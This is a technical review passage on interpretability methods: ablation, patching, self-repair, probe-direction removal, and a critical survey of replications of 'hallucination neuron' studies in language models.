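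The best-known backups are attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary", and three heads called name movers help write that name to the stream. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the eight backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

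Other researchers had already identified those eight heads. To find unknown backups, Gong and colleagues start from a set S of components that are known to matter, and compare the effect of each other component u with and without S:

growth of u = effect of ablating u with S ablated − effect of ablating u with S intact

In the example, when S contains only M, the effect of ablating B grows from 0 to 2, while the effects of ablating D and R stay at 3 and 0. Gong and colleagues measure the effect on the probabilities of all next tokens instead of on Y, so their method needs no labels. They also prove that measurements on the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component, because a perfectly silent backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone.

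When S was the three name movers, the growth score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When S was three other heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, the growth score's AUROC was only about 0.40, so heavy damage alone does not reveal the backups.

The method did less well outside this circuit. In twelve further tests on four kinds of mechanism, the growth score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. Applying the method to neurons would also take a lot of compute. It needs two runs per neuron, or about 700,000 runs to cover all the neurons of Gemma 3 4B on a single set of prompts, so a less compute-intensive screen would have to narrow down the candidates first.

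Some behaviours seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search of four models for a backup to the circuit that handles whether a noun refers to something alive. With that circuit removed, the same search method found almost nothing that could replace it, though the method could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

### Redundant causes

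Philosophers had already found this problem in the counterfactual theory of causation, which says that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard counterexample, known as overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. In a related case, known as preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

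Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability inherits both problems because ablation applies the counterfactual test. Backup heads are a case of preemption, since the name movers' activity keeps the backups from contributing as much as they could. Mueller says a simple ablation finds the preempting cause and misses only the backup. That is true when the backup replaces only part of the lost contribution, but in the example B replaces all of M's contribution, so ablating each neuron separately misses both.

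Overdetermination needs a different remedy. In the earlier example of a model that switches to French whenever either of two neurons is active, zeroing one neuron doesn't change the other, so holding the other at its normal value makes no difference. But zeroing both prevents the switch, and activating one on a prompt where both are inactive causes it. Mueller therefore recommends ablating sets of components, and activating components as well as removing them. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of duplicate components in these models usually add up, so each still has some measurable effect of its own.

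Ablating components one at a time can understate how much they matter together. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and picked out components with large gradients but little effect when ablated. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but that figure compares the joint drop with the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops, so the true excess is smaller. In one of the ten trained models, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy, but removing the components together reduced it from 73 per cent to zero. Ye did not record how the remaining components reacted to each ablation, so these components could be backups or duplicates.

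Patching in both directions can expose redundancy without a search through sets of neurons. In the network with B, patching M from a harmless request into one that mentions a weapon doesn't change Y. Patching M the other way raises Y by 2, because B is inactive when D is zero. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two effects the interaction between a component and the rest of the model. Here it is 0 − 2 = −2. A negative interaction means the rest of the model makes the component matter less. They found that negative interactions explain why the backup name movers score so low in ordinary patching.

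Using only the second direction would create new errors, because some heads in the same circuit matter only while other heads are active, and patching them alone into the altered prompt has almost no effect. How much the direction matters depends on the prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two directions' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two directions to find alternative routes that are each enough on their own. In the name-mover circuit, these routes usually join components in nearby layers, so those layers are a reasonable place to start looking for a neuron's substitute.

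### Neurons that oppose the cause from the start

Self-repair can also appear without any backup. Let M add 3 to Y, and let a later neuron C copy M and subtract 1:

C = M

Y = 3M − C

When M is 1, Y is 2. Zeroing M lowers Y by 2, because it also removes C's opposition. If C is held at its normal value, zeroing M lowers Y by 3. Both numbers are correct, but 2 is the effect of deleting M from the model and 3 is M's own contribution, so researchers should specify which one they are reporting.

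By the formula above, self-repair is −2 − (−3) = 1, although C has done nothing new. We can distinguish C from a backup by zeroing it in the intact model. This raises Y by 1, whereas zeroing B had no effect.

Rushing and Nanda found neurons like C when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. A few neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons had counteracted the head before the ablation and did so less afterwards. The main contributors varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

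They also found that the final rescaling step produces self-repair, although it has no neurons at all. This step divides the stream vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the divisor drops to S′ and everything left counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

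If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2 per cent change in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure rough. They advise holding the divisor at its normal value and avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the vector's length most.

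They suggest that models repair themselves because many layers do similar work, each correcting whatever error the earlier layers have left. A later layer would then do more whenever an earlier one did less, even if training hadn't prepared it for damage. The evidence is mixed, since some kinds of head don't seem to have substitutes. Overall, they judge self-repair "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

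### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They think most self-repair works as C does, with later neurons responding to the ablated one in the same proportion before and after the ablation. On this view, what looks like a reaction is the usual response to a smaller signal.

Researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin by which each model favoured the right verdict over the wrong one. A large part of the decision depended on one neuron in Llama and on two neurons in each of the other models. Giving these core neurons their values from the partner statement removed 52.7 to 56.6 per cent of the margin.

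To compare interventions of different strength, Ahmad and colleagues put them on one scale. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a. Any replacement value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its value between the two statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

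Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 3. Zeroing the neuron is a dose of −3 on the true statement, which reverses the neuron's normal signal and triples it, and a dose of +3 on the false statement, which triples the signal without reversing it. Mean ablation can go wrong too. If the neuron's average activation is 3, the dose for this pair is 0, as intended. But for a pair with activations of 3.6 and 3.4, the same replacement is a dose of −5 on the statement with 3.6. With either method, the dose varies between prompts and the researcher doesn't choose it.

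Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond to the dose. They chose units whose output vectors favour or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", using only the weights. Some were MLP neurons and others were directions in the output of attention heads or MLPs. With the core at dose λ, they replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the margin, E, is the unit's contribution to the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1 it was close to a straight line:

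E = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Neuron C illustrates the law. Suppose M is 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones. At dose λ on a true statement, M and C both equal λ, and C equals −λ on the partner. Replacing C with its partner value therefore raises Y by 2λ, so E is −2λ, "own" is 0 and γ is −2. C follows the same equation at every dose, but it opposes the right verdict at the normal dose, contributes nothing at dose 0 and supports the right verdict at dose −1.

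Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though this ratio may be specific to units chosen for their link to these words. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch at a threshold, though smooth curves other than a straight line would also fit. The response levelled off beyond −1, where many zero ablations fall.

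A negative slope doesn't by itself show that a unit was opposing the core before the ablation, because the backup B has one too. With M as the core and a harmless request as the partner, B's contribution is 1 − λ, which is zero in the normal run and rises linearly as M's signal falls. Distinguishing B from C requires the value of E at the normal dose. Ahmad and colleagues report clear opposition at that dose for one featured unit in each model. The one in Qwen went from −5.7 in the normal run to +8.7 at the strongest dose. But many of the units in Llama contributed almost nothing in the normal run, so "release of opposition" overstates what the data show for them.

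The same question arises for GPT-2's name movers. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active. But the eight backup heads in Gong and colleagues' study together contributed +0.57 to the right name before any ablation. Although the two studies measure contributions differently, this looks more like heads increasing their support for the right name than reducing their opposition to it.

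Uncontrolled doses could explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Even if every later neuron responded to the dose exactly linearly, the repair would vary between prompts because the dose does. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than the earlier estimate. However, they changed one or two neurons on a single task and measured the result at a single token, while Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads on all kinds of text. The law is well supported for true-or-false verdicts, but it is still unclear whether it covers self-repair in general, particularly for behaviours that develop over a whole answer, such as hallucination.

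These results suggest that it is better to patch a neuron's activation from a matched prompt in several steps than to set it to zero once. If the effect grows steadily as the change in activation gets larger, the size of any single step matters less.

### Removing a direction without removing the information

Many researchers ablate a probe's direction by subtracting the part of the stream vector along it. If the model's answers don't change, they conclude that the model does not use the information the probe detected. This assumes that the ablation removed the information. Jiang (2026) tested this assumption in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation.

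The main experiments used four-layer transformers and other small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, or how deeply its brackets were nested. In 58 of 60 trained models, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a newly trained probe by at most 0.02.

Suppose the stream stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. The model's answers collapse if later layers read the first copy and stay the same if they read the second. In both cases y is still in the stream, so the ablation shows only whether later layers depend on the first copy, not whether the model needs y.

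Jiang's remedy is to train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance. As a control, Jiang removes the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about reordering objects, removing one direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which would have suggested that the models did not use these representations. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4 per cent.

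The larger ablation is less selective, however. It often removed close to 100 of the 128 dimensions, and in several cases a new probe still did better than chance at that limit. On the bracket task, removing that many random directions also damaged the model's performance. The random control removes the same number of directions, but the activations may vary by a different amount along them. One trained model gave the result expected of a real read-out. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was right 51.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and the model solved the task as well as before.

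The same check works for a set of neurons. After ablating ten neurons that predict hallucination, one can train a probe on the other neurons in the layer. The probe will often succeed, since randomly chosen neurons can predict hallucination almost as well as selected ones. If the ablation had no effect, that is still evidence that those ten neurons don't cause hallucination, provided that no backup replaced them. But it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information they carry, because the model could still get that information from the other neurons.

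This bears on a proposal to accept a safety probe's direction as a cause of refusal or sycophancy only if removing it changes how often the behaviour occurs. A developer who wants to suppress sycophancy by removing a direction can use this test to find out whether the edit works, whatever the reason. It is a weaker test of necessity, because a model may pass the same information through other directions or rebuild it in later layers. Training a new probe after the ablation takes little compute and can detect information left in the same layer, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

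### Sufficient but not necessary

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network with no backups and no counterweights. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a model in which components contribute additively to a score. As in attribution patching, the effect of patching depends on the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts, while the effect of zeroing depends on its activation on the prompt being run. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

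Suppose a model adds the activations of two neurons to get a score, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. Both activations are 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either neuron from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer to "yes". Zeroing either neuron on B gives −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Ablation therefore makes neither neuron seem necessary for the answer, even though patching either one is sufficient to change it. A researcher who recorded the score instead of the answer would see that each ablation raised it by 0.5. Real networks are more complicated because removing an attention head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais found that in small transformers, the larger this change was, the less accurately the simple theory predicted the edited model.

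In *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a similar gap in a full-sized model. They gave a Gemma 2 model 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and used different instructions to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each of these modes, they found the eight main directions in which activations differed from those under neutral instructions. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a run in the same mode had less than 7 per cent of the maximum effect. The researchers conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly.

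The contrast is smaller than it looks because the two percentages are on different scales. For adding directions, 100 per cent means the full shift between neutral and sycophantic behaviour. For removing them, it means the disruption caused by zeroing the entire layer, which is far more than losing one mode would cause. The directions were also removed only at the last token, so attention in later layers could still read the instructions in the prompt again. Removing the directions at every token and measuring how far the model's behaviour returns to neutral would put both tests on the same scale.

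## The case of hallucination neurons, from probe to intervention

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, and that amplifying those neurons makes the model more compliant. Several other researchers have since repeated or extended the work, so the findings have been through most of the tests described so far.

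### Choosing the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

They scored each neuron at each token by its CETT:

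CETT_j = |a_j| × |w_j| / |m|

Here a_j is the neuron's activation, |w_j| is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and |m| is the length of the MLP block's output. With an activation of 5, a vector of length 0.4 and a block output of length 40, CETT is 0.05, so the neuron's contribution is a twentieth as long as the block's output.

Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of "causal efficacy", but it depends on the length of w_j, not its direction. The score is the same whether later layers use the neuron's contribution or ignore it. CETT also drops the sign of the activation, so activations of −5 and 5 get the same score even though they push the residual stream in opposite directions.

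For each response, the researchers averaged a neuron's CETT separately over the answer tokens and over all other tokens. They then trained an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, so that it would not pick neurons that are active whenever the model states an answer. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. They made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them in total.

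The table gives the percentage of responses that probes classified correctly, using either the H-neurons or the same number of random neurons. The last two columns are for questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist.

| Model | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, H-neurons | Invented, random | Invented, H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
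| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

H-neurons predicted false answers better than random neurons did in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where they did worse. They also did better in all six models on biomedical questions and on a second set of general questions. This is good evidence that H-neurons predict false answers to factual questions.

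The probe's success is weaker evidence that these neurons help produce false answers than that they predict them, because Gao and colleagues measured the neurons on answer tokens that the model had already written. The probe may therefore have picked neurons that respond to a false answer after the model has written it.

### Scaling the neurons

To test for causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance. These were answering a question with a false premise, following a passage that contains false information, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and carrying out a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency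 to give in to a doubting user rose and then fell.

The researchers selected the neurons for their link to factual errors, but measured compliance after scaling them. They connect the two by proposing that hallucination is a form of over-compliance, in which the model supplies an answer because the user expects one. That may be right, but testing it would require measuring whether scaling the neurons changes how often the model answers ordinary questions falsely. In the test with a false passage, the researchers prompt the model to answer from the passage, so a model that repeats the false information is following instructions.

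Later papers have blurred this difference. Chen and colleagues cite the study as showing that suppressing the neurons reduces errors on factual questions, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) at one point cites it as showing that scaling changes hallucination rates.

The scaling experiments also lack a control. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection, but they describe no experiment in which they scaled random neurons. They show that multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor multiplies its CETT by roughly the same factor. This confirms that the intervention changes the neuron's contribution as intended, but the same relationship would hold for any other neuron.

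TriviaQA would not have been a clean test of suppression either, because Gao and colleagues used it to choose the strength of the L1 penalty. They maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This guards against picking neurons the model needs for everything, but it also favours sets whose suppression happens to help on TriviaQA.

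### A replication with five checks

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They proposed five checks as a minimum standard for claims that a behaviour is located in a few neurons. The table gives their results for Gemma on trivia, biomedical and web-search questions, in that order. They acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb.

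| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do neurons outside the selection closely track the selected ones? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 70%, 100%, 100% |
| Does the selection survive resampling of the data? | Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Does an L2 probe rank the same neurons highest? | Less than half in common | 10%, 25%, 0% |
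| Do random neurons from the same layers have the same effect? | No threshold given | See below |
| Do other datasets and models give the same neurons? | Overlap near zero | 4, 1 and 0 neurons shared by pairs of datasets |

The first three results are consistent with L1 choosing arbitrarily among similar neurons. In the fifth check, the trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and web-search lists shared one, and the biomedical and web-search lists shared none. Four is far more than we would expect by chance if every neuron were equally likely to be selected. But some neurons vary more than others, and L1 may pick them for almost any label, so a fairer comparison would be with neurons selected for something unrelated to hallucination.

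Detection held up well on trivia and biomedical questions, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.974 in Gemma, but the AUROC was only 0.628 on web-search questions. Cavus and colleagues say their results exceed the original ones on the first two datasets, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Theirs are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons.

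The probes also worked to some extent on datasets they were not trained on. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. Vaddi and Vaddi found much less transfer in five other models, with an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Their six domains included judging the sentiment of financial news, finding security flaws in code and making moral judgements, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. A wrong guess about sentiment has little in common with an invented fact, so the poor transfer may be due more to this broad label than to the nature of hallucination. The two results are compatible if the neurons predict failures to recall facts but not errors in general.

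### Why suppression lowered accuracy

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured how many of 500 questions the models answered correctly. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

| Share of answers correct | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
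| Gemma, trivia | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The paper reports that zeroing the selected neurons had a significant effect "beyond random baselines" (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma). But the test it used, McNemar's, compared the zeroed model with the unchanged one, so it shows only that zeroing the neurons changed the answers. It doesn't show that the effect was larger than that of zeroing random neurons. In Gemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is five questions out of 500, and nobody tested whether it is more than noise. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the 0.9 points from zeroing the selected ones.

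The p-values may also be too small. A drop of 2.4 points is a net loss of 12 questions out of 500, which gives p < 0.001 only if no question changed from wrong to right. That is unlikely when answers are sampled at random, so the test probably pooled the five runs and treated repeated answers to the same question as independent.

The direction of the effect is a bigger problem for the claim. If these neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have made the answers more accurate, but accuracy fell in both models. There are at least three possible explanations:

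- The scoring counted refusals as wrong. If suppression made the model decline more questions, as the over-compliance account predicts, it would lose some correct answers and gain nothing for the false ones it avoided.
- The selection differed from the original. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight. Their sets may therefore include neurons that are more active in correct answers, and suppressing those could well cause errors.
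- The intervention may simply have disturbed the model. Doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, whereas a neuron that promotes false answers should have opposite effects when it is suppressed and when it is amplified.

Reporting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would distinguish the first explanation from the others. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the interventions harmed unrelated abilities, and they call that test the most important next step.

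### Direct tests on false answers

Vaddi and Vaddi measured how scaling the selected neurons changed the rate of false answers, which the original study had not done. They scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them lowered it by 0.06, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. Scaling random neurons had no effect either.

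They conclude that H-neurons are markers of hallucination but not "causal levers" at this level of sparsity. The experiment doesn't settle this, for two reasons. Most of the tasks offer a few fixed answers, so scaling could have changed the probabilities of those answers without changing which one the model chose. They also calculated CETT without dividing by the block's output, so their neurons may differ from those the original method would have selected. Even so, any effect on these tasks must be small.

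Vankadaru and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with four models and four sets of medical questions. The table gives the AUROC of their best probe in each model and of a probe on 500 random neurons from the same layer. The results pool all the datasets, and the models' error rates differ greatly between them. PMC-LLaMA got 75 per cent of the questions wrong on one dataset and 7 per cent on another. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector whose only input is the dataset a question comes from, calculated from those error rates.

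| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, recognising the dataset would be enough to explain nearly all of the probe's success. Within either of the two sets of exam questions, PMC-LLaMA's probes scored only about 0.55 to 0.60. Llama 3.1's probes scored between 0.77 and 0.87 within those same sets, so its signal is clearly real. Dataset recognition may also help explain why random neurons do as well as selected ones once there are around 300 of them. Almost any few hundred neurons probably contain enough information to tell an exam question from a question about a research abstract.

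The choice of score, like the choice of token position, changed the list of neurons but hardly affected accuracy. The top 50 neurons by CETT and the top 50 by the gate's part of the activation had at most about four in common.

Vankadaru and colleagues steered each model at the layer with the best probe. They tried the neurons with the highest CETT, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the difference between the average activations for false and correct answers. Changing the selected neurons moved their measure of the output by 0.012, against 0.008 for random neurons. The difference of 0.0042 had a 95 per cent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero. Making the intervention stronger did not change the accuracy of the answers.

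They also ran McNemar's test for each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, this time comparing targeted steering with the controls. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a difference, because Llama 3.1 gave only 89 false answers on the easiest dataset and the researchers had set aside only a fifth of the data for the intervention. The more reliable results from the harder datasets also showed no advantage for targeted steering.

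### Two interventions that did change answers

Chen and colleagues obtained a more positive result with made-up references. They selected a separate set of neurons for each field of a reference, from 30 for the DOI (a reference's permanent identifier) to 224 for the title, out of the 1.77 million in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the percentage of references in which each field was correct when they intervened on that field's neurons.

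| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Zeroing the selected neurons made titles and authors more accurate, as one would expect if the neurons cause errors, but it made years and venues less accurate. Each condition covers only about a hundred references, so a gain of 6 points is about six references. Chen and colleagues compared the selected neurons with random ones across the five fields and got a p-value of 0.062, which is weak evidence of a difference.

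Zeroing a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score on titles by 16 points, which is puzzling because random neurons had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. The random sets may have included a few very influential neurons by chance, or the sample may be too small to give stable figures. In either case, some of the selected neurons' advantage comes from the large drop in the random control.

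Chen and colleagues regard the effect of amplification as their clearest evidence, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Multiplying the title neurons' activation by four also reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4 per cent, which looks more like general damage than an increase in one kind of error. Doubling their activation lowered title accuracy by only 3 points.

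An intervention can also have a much larger effect than random controls without having the effect its designer intended. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied SAE features in Qwen3.6-27B that indicate whether the model recognises a name. The best single feature distinguished known names from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not improve the model's judgement of when to decline. Ablating the top 200 features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random ones, so these features evidently affect how the model answers. But ablating them made the model invent more. On questions about known names, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to none.

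### The compliance result with random controls

A personal project ran the control missing from the original compliance result by also scaling random sets of neurons. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and found 38 neurons that detected false answers with 76.5 per cent accuracy. According to the project's log, *Week 2*, raising these neurons' scaling factor from 0 to 3 increased agreement with a false passage from 64.2 to 70.5 per cent on 1,000 questions. The slope was 2.09 percentage points per unit of scaling, compared with 0.02 for eight random sets. On questions with false premises, the slope was 1.55 points, and three random sets had slopes close to zero.

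This is informal work on one model, but it addresses the most obvious objection to the compliance result. Fully answering that objection would require random sets of neurons matched for activity, because tripling a small activation changes little.

Nguyen's closer analysis also limits what the result shows. Only 138 of the 1,000 answers ever changed with the scaling factor. The neuron with the largest probe weight had an AUROC of 0.59 by itself and dropped out of the selection under a stronger penalty. When Nguyen averaged CETT over whole responses, 36 of the 38 neurons tracked the length of the response more closely than its truth. With one version of the prompt, strong scaling appeared to reduce compliance, but only because the model had started writing out its answers instead of giving an option's letter. The project's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* describes the effect as closer to "content-following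 plus format drift" than to a dial for obedience. The project had not tested whether scaling harmed the model's other abilities.

### What role the neurons play

For factual errors, the evidence best fits the view that these neurons are read-outs, which predict errors without causing them. They predict false answers to factual questions, but the studies that compared them properly with random neurons found that intervening on them had no reliable effect on how often the model is wrong. There could still be an effect of up to about one percentage point, or a larger one that is hidden because other neurons compensate, since so many carry similar information. Chen and colleagues' results for titles and authors are the main reason to doubt the read-out view, and repeating the experiment with a few thousand references would show whether those results hold.

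At least some of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B seem to have a small but real effect on compliance. If so, they are either drivers or mediators of compliance, even if they are only read-outs for factual error. The name "hallucination neurons" would then be misleading, because it describes how researchers found them and not what they do.

No experiment so far has shown whether hallucination neurons are drivers or mediators. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened in one layer at a time and left interventions across layers to future work. The other neuron studies scaled their selected neurons in every layer at once, so they could not detect whether one neuron was passing on another's signal. No study seems to have been published that tests how these neurons affect each other from layer to layer.

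Such a test would be feasible in Gemma 3 4B. Cavus and colleagues found three neurons in both Gemma's list for trivia and MedGemma's list for biomedical questions: neuron 4146 in layer 16, neuron 3593 in layer 26 and neuron 5754 in layer 29. The false-passage task is a better place to start than trivia, where the total effect is too close to zero to divide. The metric could be the margin between the answer in the passage and the true answer.

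A test could set the layer-16 neuron to its value from a prompt with a truthful passage, measure the change in the margin, and then repeat the measurement with the two later neurons held at their normal values. If one neuron has too little effect to measure, the test could use all the selected neurons in its layer instead. Both steps would use random neurons with similar activity, from the same layers, as controls. If holding the later neurons removed a large fraction of the change, that would indicate that they mediate the layer-16 neuron's signal. If it removed almost none, that would indicate that they are separate drivers relative to that neuron, provided they have effects of their own. Running the test separately on the prompt's tokens and on the answer's tokens would also deal with the loop through the generated text.
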